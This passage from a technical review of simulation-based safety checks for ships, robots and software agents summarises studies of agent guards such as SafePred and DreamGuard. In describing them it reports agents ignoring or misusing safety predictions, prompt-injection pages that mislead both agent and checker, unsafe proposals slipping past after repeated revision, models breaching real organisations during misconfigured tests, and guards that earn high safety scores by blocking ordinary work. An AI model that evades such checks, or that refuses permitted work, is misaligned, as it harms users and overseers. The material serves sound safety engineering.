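4. The robot carried out the five steps of the sequence with the best score, then chose again.

The researchers compared a perfect simulator with three flawed ones. One added random errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to each coordinate of the predicted object positions. In another, the arm responded too weakly to its commands, and in the third it responded too strongly. The errors affected only the check, and the robot always acted in the unaltered simulator. Each row of the table covers 600 episodes, except the last, which combines the 1,800 episodes with flawed simulators.

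| Simulator in the check | Candidates | Task completed safely | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Errors in object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| All three flawed simulators | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

Choosing among 75 candidates more than halved the violation rate with a perfect simulator, but lowered it by only 1.2 percentage points with the flawed simulators, a drop small enough to be due to chance. On average, the flawed simulators did no clear harm, but they lost about four-fifths of the safety benefit.

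A robot can choose an unsafe action for two reasons. The check may predict the violation but accept it because the action makes good progress, which is a fault in the weights. Or the simulator may predict no violation, which is a missed hazard. To isolate missed hazards, Khattar and colleagues took recorded decisions from the 40 easier cases with position errors. For each decision, they picked the candidate with the best task score among those with no predicted violation. This rule chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions when limited to the first five candidates, and in 161 when all 75 were available.

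More candidates therefore gave the check more chances to find an action that was unsafe but looked safe. Part of the increase may instead come from which decisions were counted. The count for five candidates leaves out 268 decisions where none of the first five looked safe, but the count for 75 includes all of them. In separate runs with errors in the arm's response, missed hazards also increased with the number of candidates, from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong. A filter that uses the same simulator can't remove these unsafe actions, because they already looked safe in that simulator.

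Some tasks went much worse with more candidates. In the hardest human-safety cases, where the simulated arm responded too strongly, going from 30 to 75 candidates lowered safe completion from 82 to 70 per cent and raised violations from 10 to 18 per cent. In a banana-placing task, where the simulated arm responded too weakly, going from 5 to 50 candidates raised violations from 40 to 80 per cent.

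Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, and each banana figure is based on ten episodes. The human-safety result is better supported. With 18 repetitions per case instead of ten, safe completion fell from 77 to 64 per cent and violations rose from 13 to 20 per cent. A similar pattern in an obstacle-avoidance group weakened with the extra repetitions.

The whole study ran in simulation, so the "perfect" check had an exact copy of the robot's world, which no real robot has. Each prediction also covered only five steps, which left little time for errors to grow. Khattar and colleagues cite *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods of judging robot behaviour. They report its observation that researchers have hardly explored how far a robot can search for actions that score well under such a method before the score stops reflecting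 performance on the task.

### Wider margins

A wider margin is the easiest remedy, but the width needed depends on the number of candidates. Suppose predicted closest approaches have a random error with a standard deviation of 50 metres. For a single candidate, a margin of 82 metres covers 95 per cent of cases. If the errors are independent, covering 50 candidates at once with the same confidence takes about 155 metres.

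As with the slower obstacle in the crossing, no single margin suits every candidate. When the simulator omits the steering delay, the 30-degree turn needs 110 extra metres, the 45-degree turn needs 163, and slowing down needs none. The designer can set a separate margin for each type of manoeuvre if there are enough recorded examples of each.

### Randomised selection

The check can choose a candidate at random, with better-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen, instead of always taking the top one. Khattar and colleagues gave each candidate a probability proportional to exp(βR/σ), where R is its score (higher is better here), σ is the typical spread of scores, and β controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. A candidate that scores a tenth of σ below another is about a fifth as likely to be chosen at β = 16, and nearly as likely at β = 0.5.

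The table shows the best of the settings that the researchers highlight for each error, always with 75 candidates.

| Simulator error | Violations, top score | Violations, random draw | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions | 9.8% | 8.2% | β = 2 |
| Arm too weak | 7.8% | 5.2% | β = 16 |
| Arm too strong | 9.5% | 7.2% | β = 8 |

Safe completion also improved, by 1 to 4 percentage points. But the best setting differed for each error, and a designer who knew which error the simulator had could correct that error instead. Picking the best of several settings after seeing the results also introduces the selection bias that the method is meant to reduce.

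On a ship, drawing a new manoeuvre every five seconds would also cause the constant switching that the penalties for changing the command are meant to prevent, so the program would have to keep each choice for several minutes.

### Recalibrating the score

Recalibration uses examples with known outcomes to change how much the check relies on each part of the score. Khattar and colleagues used saved decisions to fit new weights for safety and task progress. In the hardest human-safety cases with the overly strong arm, the new weights raised safe completion from 68 to 86 per cent. Both results used 75 candidates and random selection.

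The benefit didn't carry over to the other errors. In 57 cases not used for fitting, the violation rate fell only from 5.4 to 4.4 per cent with the overly strong arm and rose from 3.2 to 5.1 per cent with the weak one. With errors in object positions, the fitted weight for safety was zero, so the check ignored predicted violations. The violation rate rose from 8.5 to 9.2 per cent, even though the researchers tested these weights on the cases they had used to fit them.

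Bakshi and Bose instead calibrate how hard the planner searches. Someone picks the better proposal in each of 100 pairs generated by the planner, and the program calculates c, the share of pairs that the score orders the same way. It then estimates the correlation between score and truth as sin(π(c − ½)). If c is 75 per cent, the estimate is 0.71 and the planner searches with moderate strength. If c is 50 per cent or less, the score is no better than chance and the planner doesn't search.

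This was the safest remedy they tested. With pairs ranked by the true result, the robot succeeded in every run of the drawer task and a plate-sliding task. However, it achieved only 86 to 94 per cent of the copied policy's return on these tasks, so using the copied policy without searching would have been better. Calibration also fails if the person ranking the pairs has the same bias as the score. When the person who had labelled the training data also ranked the 100 pairs, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs.

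A common alternative is to train several models and treat their disagreement as a measure of error. In these tests, the disagreement underestimated the error by a factor of up to 2.8, because models trained on the same labels made the same mistakes.

### Correcting the simulator during operation

A program can continually check its simulator by comparing rollouts with own ship's actual motion. If it orders a turn and the compass heading hasn't changed ten seconds later, it can detect the steering delay long before the closest approach. It can then include the delay in the next rollouts, which is better than adding a margin because it corrects each candidate by the right amount.

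*Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Enhanced Navigation of Autonomous Surface Vessels* (2024) does this for wind, waves and current. A program called a disturbance observer estimates the outside forces from the vessel's actual motion, and the controller adds them to its ship model. In simulation, this correction kept the vessel on its path in conditions that otherwise pushed it off course. The vessel also kept clear of obstacles and shallow water when the model's parameters were 5 per cent wrong.

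The correction has its own errors. The estimates lag slightly behind the real forces, and the controller assumes that the forces stay constant over the whole horizon, so it would still fail to predict a gust or a change of current around a headland. A general disturbance force may also hide the real fault. If the program attributed the effect of a steering delay to a current, the correction would be wrong as soon as the ship turned the other way.

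### Error bounds from logged data

Conformal prediction uses a log of past errors to bound the next one, without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. Suppose own ship has recorded 99 encounters together with the simulator's predictions. The program finds the largest prediction error in each encounter and sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest. If the next encounter resembles the logged ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The probability that it will not exceed the 95th-smallest logged error is therefore at least 95 per cent.

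*Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a bound of this type for errors in estimating a system's state. It treats each run as a single sample, so the bound still holds when errors within a run depend on one another and grow over time. The method needs logs of the true state, which on a ship would require an independent and more accurate position measurement.

In the crossing, the log could correct for the steering delay even if nobody had noticed it. If all the logged encounters contained 30-degree turns like this one, the bound would be about 110 metres, the required distance would rise to 560 metres, and the check would choose the 45-degree turn. But if only four of the 99 encounters contained a turn, their errors could be the four largest, all ranked above the 95th, and the bound would not account for the delay.

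Selection makes this harder, because the bound has to hold for whichever candidate is chosen. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), on clinical decisions, divides the permitted probability of error among all the policies so that the user can select any of them. Dividing 5 per cent among 52 manoeuvres would give each about 0.1 per cent, and each would need at least 1,039 logged runs, or about 54,000 altogether. A detailed simulator could produce that many, but the bound would then cover the difference between two simulators, not the difference between a simulator and actual conditions at sea.

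The list of policies also has to stay fixed, since adding one after seeing the results requires a new argument. The existing one therefore can't be applied directly to the branching-course method, which builds new candidates from the boat's current motion.

The log also becomes out of date once the check uses it. A wider margin makes own ship turn earlier, so other crews respond differently and new encounters no longer resemble the logged ones. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses this by combining repeated policy updates with a more robust form of conformal prediction.

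It may be more practical to test the whole system than to bound the error of every candidate. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) runs a policy from simulation in its production setting, in batches, and calculates an upper bound on its safety cost after each batch. The policy is approved if the bound falls below a limit before the data budget runs out. The probability of approving an unsafe policy stays below a chosen level even though the results are checked after every batch. But this result applies to the policy as a whole and can't show whether the next action is safe.

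### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

All these bounds assume that current conditions resemble the recorded ones, so the agent also needs a way to detect when they don't. *Digital Twin-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (Isaku, Sartaj and Ali, 2025) describes a digital twin made of two neural networks. The first predicts a vessel's speed, turning and similar quantities for the next 60 seconds, based on the last 60. The second compresses each predicted state into a few numbers and reconstructs the state from them. Because it was trained only on normal voyages, it reconstructs unfamiliar states badly. The twin raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is more than three standard deviations above its average in training.

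The researchers tested this on five simulated vessels with faulty position sensors, rudder errors and sudden currents. The detection score is the probability that the twin rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar state as stranger than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the score reached 99 per cent for several vessels.

A follow-up with a similar method used a ferry in a professional bridge simulator. Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, gradually added wind, waves and current partway through 20-minute manoeuvres. The detection score was 97.5 per cent, and the twin could correctly classify about 95 per cent of both normal and disturbed cases at the same threshold. If it classified each minute separately, that would still mean a false alarm in about one normal minute in 20,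 or some 70 a day. A crew would soon stop taking the alarms seriously, so the program would have to wait for several in a row, which would delay the warning.

The second twin also estimates its uncertainty by repeating each prediction with parts of the network randomly switched off. On the ferry, most alarms came with high uncertainty. On a simulated office robot with noisy position data, the twin flagged about half of the predictions but rated none as uncertain. Isaku and colleagues suspect that it was overconfident.

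The twin raises an alarm when a state is unfamiliar, whether or not the simulator's prediction is wrong. If the steering delay was present in all the training voyages, the twin would raise no alarm, even though the collision check's simulator left the delay out. A strong but well-measured current could trigger an alarm even though the simulator handles it correctly. The alarm is therefore best used as a reason to be more careful, for example by slowing down or calling an officer while there is still time to act.

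Real examples of unfamiliar conditions are also hard to collect. Isaku and colleagues began gathering data from a physical robot but found that adding faults to its sensors or motors could be unsafe. They suggest driving it over sandy or oily floors, or placing transparent glass in its way.

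## Using the check on software agents

A software agent driven by a language model acts by clicking on web pages, typing commands and calling tools, such as a program that sends email. Suppose a company asks one to free up space on a full server, and the agent considers deleting the old log files. No equation of motion predicts the result. The amount of space freed is easy to work out, but the harm depends on whether anyone still needs the logs, perhaps for an audit next month.

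A check for software agents can have the same parts as one for ships. The candidates are possible next clicks or commands, a rollout predicts what one of them would do, and the hazard score usually reflects broken rules rather than distances. To predict the consequences, the agent can use a language model instead of a ship model, or try the action in an isolated copy of the system.

### Predictions in words

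*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys *text world models*, which take the current state and a candidate action and return a description of the next state. A language model can write this description itself or write a program that simulates the system. The program gives the same answer every time and people can inspect it, but it works only where the rules are fixed, as in a game or a well-defined tool. The open web has no such rules, so the language model has to predict from its general knowledge.

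The description can cover the whole next state or only what changes. A web page may contain thousands of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), while a click usually changes only a few elements, so predicting only the change takes less computation.

Prediction accuracy varies with the environment. Li and colleagues cite single-step accuracy of about 99 per cent in structured text games. If errors were independent, a 20-step rollout would be entirely correct about 82 per cent of the time. They also cite a study of less orderly settings, in which language models identified the next state more than 75 per cent of the time but rarely exceeded 65 per cent when planning whole procedures.

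A prediction can also be nearly right and still useless. On a shopping site, it may closely match the real page but omit the one product the agent was looking for. A ship simulator with a 1 per cent error usually puts the ship close to its true position, but a description of a file transfer can get everything right except the fact that the folder is public.

### Trying the action in a sandbox

A *sandbox* is an isolated copy of the system the agent works in. For a rollout, a program copies the current files, databases and settings into the sandbox, runs the candidate action there, and tests the result against the safety rules. If the action passes, the agent repeats it in the real system.

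The simulator is then almost perfectly accurate for everything inside the copy. A trial run would show that a command deletes 4,000 files instead of the intended 40. It can't show what a customer will do after receiving an email, because the customer isn't in the copy. The real system may also change between the trial and the action, for example if a colleague moves a document into the folder the agent is about to empty. A command that deletes the logs will also pass the check if no safety rule covers audits.

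A sandbox run is a simulation only if the sandbox is isolated. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

### SafePred

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to look for delayed harm. In one example, an agent trying to get a Python project running changes the version of Python that the whole computer uses. The project now works, but the package manager and other services that rely on the old version break, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system. A guard that checks only the immediate effect would probably accept the change as a harmless upgrade.

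SafePred works as follows:

1. Before the task, a language model extracts safety rules from written policies and merges duplicates. The system adds a general rule that actions must serve the user's goal.
2. At each step, the agent proposes one or more candidate actions.
3. For each candidate, a second language model receives the screen contents, the task, the rules, the current plan and up to seven recent steps. It predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task.
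4. The same model lists the rules that the action would break, and a fixed formula converts the list into a risk score.
5. If any candidates score at or below a threshold, the agent carries out one of them.
6. Otherwise, the second model explains the danger and suggests alternatives. The agent revises its plan and proposes new candidates, up to a maximum number of attempts.

For the long-term prediction, the model judges in one go whether the action will help the task, block it or do something irreversible. Chen and colleagues chose this over predicting each step in turn because those predictions drift from what really happens. Their published algorithm has no backup action for when the attempts run out.

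Tests of SafePred used OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks with opportunities for misbehaviour, and WASP, where web pages contain instructions planted by an attacker. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o and proposed one candidate action per step. HarmonyGuard, an earlier system, checks actions against rules without predicting their consequences.

| Guard | OS-Harm: kept to the rules | OS-Harm: task completed | WASP: kept to the rules | WASP: task completed |
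|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 55% | 63% |
| General safety instructions | 95% | 16% | 77% | 55% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 93% | 76% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

On OS-Harm, SafePred used nearly twice as many tokens as the unguarded agent and took about three times as long, roughly the same time as HarmonyGuard.

The evidence on delayed harm is much thinner than the table suggests. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involve it, and the unguarded agent kept to the rules in 41 of them. The agent guarded by SafePred kept to the rules in all 44. An agent with general safety instructions did too, but it completed only one task. Chen and colleagues give SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35 per cent, but that is the figure for the whole benchmark. Their other results imply 25 per cent, or 11 tasks, compared with 10 without a guard.

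Much of SafePred's benefit may come from the advice it gives the agent rather than from its predictions. When Chen and colleagues removed the explanations of risk, the agent still followed the rules in all 44 tasks but completed only seven. In a separate test on recorded WASP runs, SafePred correctly labelled 90.6 per cent of steps as safe or unsafe, only slightly more than HarmonyGuard's 89.5 per cent.

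### Asking for better candidates

SafePred's tests used one candidate action per step, so no actions were compared. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent that does compare them. It samples several candidates from a language model, filters out the clearly unreasonable ones, and uses a world model to predict the page each remaining candidate would lead to. Another model then scores each predicted result 0 if it fails the task, 0.5 if it partly completes it, and 1 if it fully completes it.

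If the highest-scoring candidate reaches a threshold, the agent carries it out. Otherwise, the first model receives the judge's reasons and proposes new candidates, while the best earlier ones stay on the list. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent carries out the highest-scoring candidate even if it is still below the threshold. That may be acceptable when the agent is choosing which page to read, but not when every remaining candidate would result in buying the wrong product.

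The agent completed 24.5 per cent of 233 tasks from the VisualWebArena benchmark. A standard agent without lookahead completed 22.7 per cent, and so did one that predicted outcomes but couldn't ask for new candidates. On 300 tasks on live websites, the agent completed 16.0 per cent, compared with 14.7 per cent for the one that couldn't ask for new candidates. Each gain is about four tasks, which could easily be due to chance. Shen and colleagues measured only whether the agent finished its tasks, so the results don't show whether it acted more safely.

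In a smaller test on 56 tasks, the agent did equally well when it started with a single candidate and used the judge's feedback to improve it. Shen and colleagues suggest that feedback may partly replace sampling. This would make sense if the samples mostly share the same mistake, because the agent can use the judge's reason for rejecting a candidate to correct the mistake, whereas another sample would probably repeat it.

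### DreamGuard

Calling a large language model before every action is slow. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 7 to 19 seconds per call for SafePred, compared with an average of 25 milliseconds for its own system. DreamGuard uses a small recurrent network that updates a fixed-size summary of the run at every step instead of rereading the whole history.

Before each action, DreamGuard does the following:

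1. A small language model converts the text of the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into numbers.
2. The recurrent network predicts what its summary would be after the action.
3. One output network estimates the probability h that the action will cause harm directly. Another estimates the risk that has built up over the run.
4. The program calculates two averages of the built-up risk: a, which fades gradually over past steps, and b, which covers only a recent window. It combines the three numbers into a score, S = 1 − (1 − w₁h)(1 − w₂a)(1 − w₃b), where the w's are weights.
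5. If h reaches one limit, the guard blocks the action. If S reaches another, it puts the action on hold. Otherwise, the agent proceeds.

Suppose an agent has found an internal file and copied it to a shared folder, and is about to create a public link to it. Each step looks routine on its own. With h = 0.2, a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and all the weights at 1, the score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.84. The built-up risk can trigger a hold even when the immediate risk looks low.

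The limits come from applying conformal prediction, the method described earlier for prediction errors, to the highest score in each safe run. This bounds how often the guard interrupts a safe run, but not how often it misses a hazard.

Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, then used the same limits on three others. They also tested SafePred on all four.

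| Benchmark | DreamGuard: unsafe runs caught | DreamGuard: false alarms | SafePred: unsafe runs caught | SafePred: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard's false-alarm rate was about three to eight times as high on the new benchmarks, because a limit calibrated on one kind of run may not suit another. It also gave less warning. It intervened before the first harmful step in 96 per cent of unsafe runs on SafetyDrift, but in only 35 per cent on ASSE-Security.

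SafePred's results look far worse here than in its developers' tests, partly because the measures differ. The developers' figures include runs in which the agent would have behaved safely anyway, and in those tests SafePred could steer the agent with advice. Lin and colleagues count how many unsafe runs each guard detected. They also developed the competing system, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

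Predicting the next state mainly reduced false alarms. When Lin and colleagues made DreamGuard score the present state instead, it caught nearly the same share of unsafe runs on ASSE-Security (76 per cent), but its false-alarm rate rose from 10 to 25 per cent. In a live test with an agent based on GPT-5.1, DreamGuard reached a safety rate of 73 per cent and a task utility of 90 per cent, the best balance of the guards tested. DreamGuard can't propose a safer action, so blocking an action may leave the task unfinished.

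### Optional and enforced predictions

The systems above differ in who decides what happens after a prediction. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this directly at the Harbin Institute of Technology. They compared three arrangements:

- With no prediction, the agent acts on its own judgement.
- With optional prediction, the agent may ask a world model about a candidate and may ignore the answer.
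- With enforced prediction, a program checks every eligible candidate, blocks those it rates as too risky, and checks each revised candidate again.

Each of four language models served as both the agent and its own world model. The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, which scores safety from 0 to 100 and deducts points for using tools, data or information flows without permission. The simulated household tasks came from IS-Bench, for which the table gives the percentage of runs that finished the task and passed all the safety checks.

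| Acting model | Digital: none | Digital: optional | Digital: enforced | Household: none | Household: optional | Household: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

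Enforcement raised the digital safety score for all four models. In the household tasks, it helped Gemini considerably, made GLM worse, and changed the other two only slightly. It also lowered GLM's score for completing digital tasks from 85.7 to 77.3, and GPT's from 89.8 to 85.2.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen as the agent with two other models as predictors, and each time reported a separate result without prediction. These three baselines should differ only by chance, and they range from 76.8 to 78.8, so Gemini's digital gain of 2.7 points is weak evidence. The evidence that optional advice made Qwen less safe is stronger, because its safety score fell by 3.4 to 5.9 points with all three predictors. Enforcement raised the score by 8.3 points in the table, but by only 2.7 and 3.7 points with the other two predictors.

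Enforced prediction used 6.3 times as many tokens as no prediction on the digital tasks and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks. Each blocked action adds a new proposal and another check, and the models have to reread much of the same history.

### How agents use the advice

Optional advice did little partly because the agents didn't always ask for it. They consulted the world model in 25 to 47 per cent of digital runs and at most 16 per cent of household runs. After consulting it in a digital task, they changed their candidate action about nine times in ten, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0 and 20 per cent.

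A low risk score could also give false reassurance. In one run, an agent drafted a compliance report and asked for a prediction before filing it, because filing would be irreversible. The world model found no violation and gave a risk score of zero. The agent filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a breach of a rule about access to related cases.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, found similar problems even with an accurate simulator. For their game, navigation and robot tasks, they cloned the environment and let the agent try actions in the clone. Most models did worse on average when they had access to the clone, except those in the GPT-5 family. Across these tasks and a set of visual questions, some agents used simulation in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, misused about 15 per cent of the predictions, and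 performed up to 5 per cent worse.

Qian and colleagues attribute this mainly to agents' difficulty in deciding when to simulate, interpreting the result and using it in later reasoning. They tested older models than Zhao and colleagues did, so the exact rates may be out of date. Larger GPT models also consulted the simulator less often than smaller ones, so it is risky to assume that more capable agents will ask for a check when they need one.

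### Risks further ahead

Zhao and colleagues tested the predictions separately, using seven models on recorded runs. Each model judged whether the current action or one of the next few would be risky. One measure was recall, the share of risky actions that the model flagged.

Recall often fell after the first action, even when overall accuracy stayed fairly high. If five actions in 100 are risky and a model flags none, its accuracy is 95 per cent but its recall is zero. Some models' recall recovered at later steps, and Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained specifically to predict what happens in agents' environments, kept a fairly stable recall when it judged later steps directly.

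Predicting several steps ahead is harder for a software agent than for a ship that holds a fixed course, because the predictor also has to predict what the agent will do next. In the log example, deleting the files may be harmless if the agent makes a backup first. A prediction for the fifth step depends on every choice the agent makes before it.

### High scores from blocking work

Zhao and colleagues altered the enforced check's feedback on the digital tasks to test whether the content of the predictions mattered. The table shows the results with Qwen as the agent.

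| Feedback | Safety score | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a sandbox trial | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Inverting the world model's predictions made the check block actions predicted to be safe and allow those predicted to be risky. The safety score still rose to 90.1, because the agent could hardly do anything. With Gemini, the inverted check scored 100 for safety but 4.7 for task completion, so a safety score means little without a completion score.

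Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanations with irrelevant text but kept the world model's original judgement of whether the action was risky, so the gate could still block the same kinds of action. The agent lost only the information it needed to find an acceptable alternative, which fits the drop in task completion.

The sandbox trials replaced the prediction with the observed result of the candidate action. Compared with normal predictions, they raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and slightly improved its task completion, but they didn't improve safety for Qwen or GLM. All three models still committed violations. Each trial covered only one action and the available safety checks, so it couldn't guarantee that the rest of the run would be safe.

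A check can identify a danger and still allow the action. In one household run, an agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The check blocked this and returned advice to switch off the strip, but the simulated strip had no switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model's output described the same danger but put the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, so the check allowed the agent to pour. The run failed its safety evaluation. Unlike a ship simulator, a language model may give different scores to the same action in the same state.

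### Lessons from ships and robots

Repeated checking protects a software agent less than it protects a ship, which can often correct a bad prediction before the danger arrives. An agent loses control of an email as soon as it sends it. The designer can recover some of this protection by dividing an action so that reversible steps come first, such as saving a draft or moving files to a holding folder. The agent can't undo the final step, so that step needs the strictest check.

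Wider safety margins don't carry over well to software agents, because two commands that differ by a single character can have completely different effects, so there is no safe distance to keep from a harmful command. Lowering the risk threshold makes the guard block more of the actions it predicts carry some risk, but a dangerous action with a predicted risk of zero will pass at any threshold.

Perturbed scenarios should be as useful for software as they are at sea, but SafePred, DreamGuard and Shen and colleagues' agent don't test each candidate under deliberately varied assumptions. For the log deletion, a designer could include one scenario in which an audit is pending, one in which a program is still writing to the logs, and one in which the folder links to a different disk. Asking a language model the same question ten times only varies its answer, because the circumstances in the question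 stay the same. Testing 52 candidates in nine scenarios each would take about 12 seconds at DreamGuard's speed, but nearly an hour at 7.3 seconds per call.

Software agents also face deliberate deception. Someone who writes a web page can plant text that misleads both the agent and the language model that predicts the consequences of its actions, because both read the page. Protection has to come from a separate source, as it does when an obstacle is missing from the radar. For example, fixed permissions can prevent the agent from deleting anything outside a temporary folder, whatever the page contains.

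Selection bias also affects checks on software agents, and letting an agent keep submitting revised proposals makes it worse. If each unsafe proposal has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 41 per cent. The program should therefore limit the number of attempts and then use a backup action, such as stopping to ask the user.

This kind of check usually suits software better than a ship, because waiting for an answer rarely does harm and the program can often restore an earlier copy of the system if something goes wrong. The designer still has to identify the points where stopping is unsafe, such as halfway through moving a database, and have the agent ask before it starts the operation.

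## Testing the check before relying on it

Testing should measure how often the check accepts an unsafe action and how often it blocks a safe one. Neither rate is much use alone, because a check that blocks every action never accepts an unsafe one.

### What to measure

Suppose a gate reviews 10,000 proposed actions, of which 100 are unsafe.

| | Gate accepts | Gate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | 10 (missed hazards) | 90 |
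| Safe action | 9,405 | 495 (needless refusals) |

The gate misses 10 per cent of the unsafe actions, but only about 0.1 per cent of the actions it accepts are unsafe. Either figure could be reported as "the miss rate", so the tester should publish the counts. The 10 per cent measures only the gate, while the 0.1 per cent also depends on how often the agent proposes unsafe actions, so it can fall without any change to the gate.

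The gate refuses only 5 per cent of safe actions, but safe actions are so much more common than unsafe ones that 85 per cent of its refusals are needless. A crew would soon lose patience with it. A selector never refuses, so the tester can instead count how often it departs needlessly from the nominal action.

The tester also needs to compare the predicted closest approach with the actual one. The check runs again every few seconds, so own ship rarely completes the manoeuvre it first chose, and the two distances can differ even if the simulator was right. To isolate errors in the model of own ship, the tester can rerun the encounter in the simulator with the commands that own ship followed and the tracks that the other vessels sailed. The largest errors matter more than the average, especially when the simulator overestimates the distance. The tester needs to record errors separately for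 each type of manoeuvre, or a large error in stopping could go unnoticed among hundreds of ordinary turns.

Time to decision runs from the moment a vessel comes within sensor range until own ship responds. In an example from *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (Arnaoot, 2025), two vessels approach head-on at 10 metres per second (19 knots) each, and one detects the other with a laser scanner at 100 metres. They would collide in 5 seconds, which Arnaoot halves to 2.5 for safety. Two scans take 0.4 seconds, the machinery and the engine take 0.5 seconds each, and an emergency stop takes 1 second, which leaves 0.1 seconds. Few boats could stop from that speed in a second. With so little margin, the tester should record the slowest decision as well as the average.

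To measure the check's effect, the tester can run the same encounters with the check on and off. Suppose 1,000 encounters produce 30 collisions without the check and 6 with it. If the check prevented 28 of the original 30, then 4 of the 6 are new collisions that it caused, and those deserve the closest study. The comparison should also include delays and unfinished voyages.

People can't review thousands of such runs by eye, so the evaluation has to be automatic. *Safety and COLREG evaluation for marine collision avoidance algorithms* (2023) addresses this need and treats compliance with the collision rules as an important measure. The scoring program should have its own definition of the rules, because reusing the rough flag for Rule 15 from the 2016 hazard formula would repeat that flag's mistakes.

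### The limits of the check's own simulator

In the small version of the crossing, own ship has to stay 150 metres from the obstacle. Suppose the check's simulator leaves out the 60-second steering delay. In a test on the same simulator, own ship makes the 30-degree turn and passes the obstacle at 183 metres. On the water, the turn would start a minute late, and without a further correction own ship would pass only about 73 metres away. More test runs would give the same wrong answer, because the check and the test both leave out the delay.

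Such tests still find programming errors. They can show that someone has swapped port and starboard, that own ship keeps switching between actions, or that computing time exceeds five seconds with eight obstacles.

An independent simulator has its own equations and data, and ideally its own programmers. For a Dutch project on autonomous shipping, the research institute MARIN developed a set of difficult encounters and tested them on its full-mission bridge simulator before the sea trials (de Jong and van Heel, 2019, *First ever autonomous vessel trials held in the North Sea*). Two simulators from different teams can still share a mistake if both use the same hull data or assume that other crews follow the rules.

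Comparing a simulator with a physical vessel can expose errors that two simulators share. In *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin*, Gezer, Moreau and colleagues (2025) ran the same manoeuvring test in a simplified simulator and with a model ship in a water basin. The table shows how far the ship typically deviated from its commanded motion.

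| Error | Simulator | Basin |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 6.2 cm | 18.0 cm |
| Heading | 0.4° | 4.3° |
| Speed | 3.1 cm/s | 3.6 cm/s |

The heading error was ten times as large in the basin as in the simulator, but a tester who compared only the speeds would have thought the simulator accurate. The simulator treats the hull as a rectangular block and leaves out the response of the thrusters, which may explain part of the difference. Gezer and colleagues intend it for early software tests. They plan to move from detailed simulation to model ships in the basin, then to a small experimental ferry and finally to a full-size research ship.

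### Searching for failures in a black box

A tester can also search for encounters that the check handles badly. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) do this without access to the tested system's code. In a co-simulation, the hull, rudder, engine, autopilot and collision avoidance system are separate compiled programs that exchange only inputs and outputs. A manufacturer can therefore submit its system for testing without revealing how it works, and the tester can replace it with another version.

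The search uses two other ships as adversaries:

1. A tool from DNV, a Norwegian classification society, generates the starting positions, courses and speeds. Sitorus and colleagues used it to create 100 cases.
2. After 250 seconds, a neural network starts to choose new waypoints for the two ships, up to five each. It can change direction by at most 30 degrees at a time, and each waypoint has to bring the ship closer to its destination.
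3. If the run ends without a failure, the network receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which the ships missed own ship. It also receives a reward for heading towards an interception and a penalty for abrupt changes of direction.
4. The network practises for 10 million steps. This took about five and a half days on 64 processor cores.

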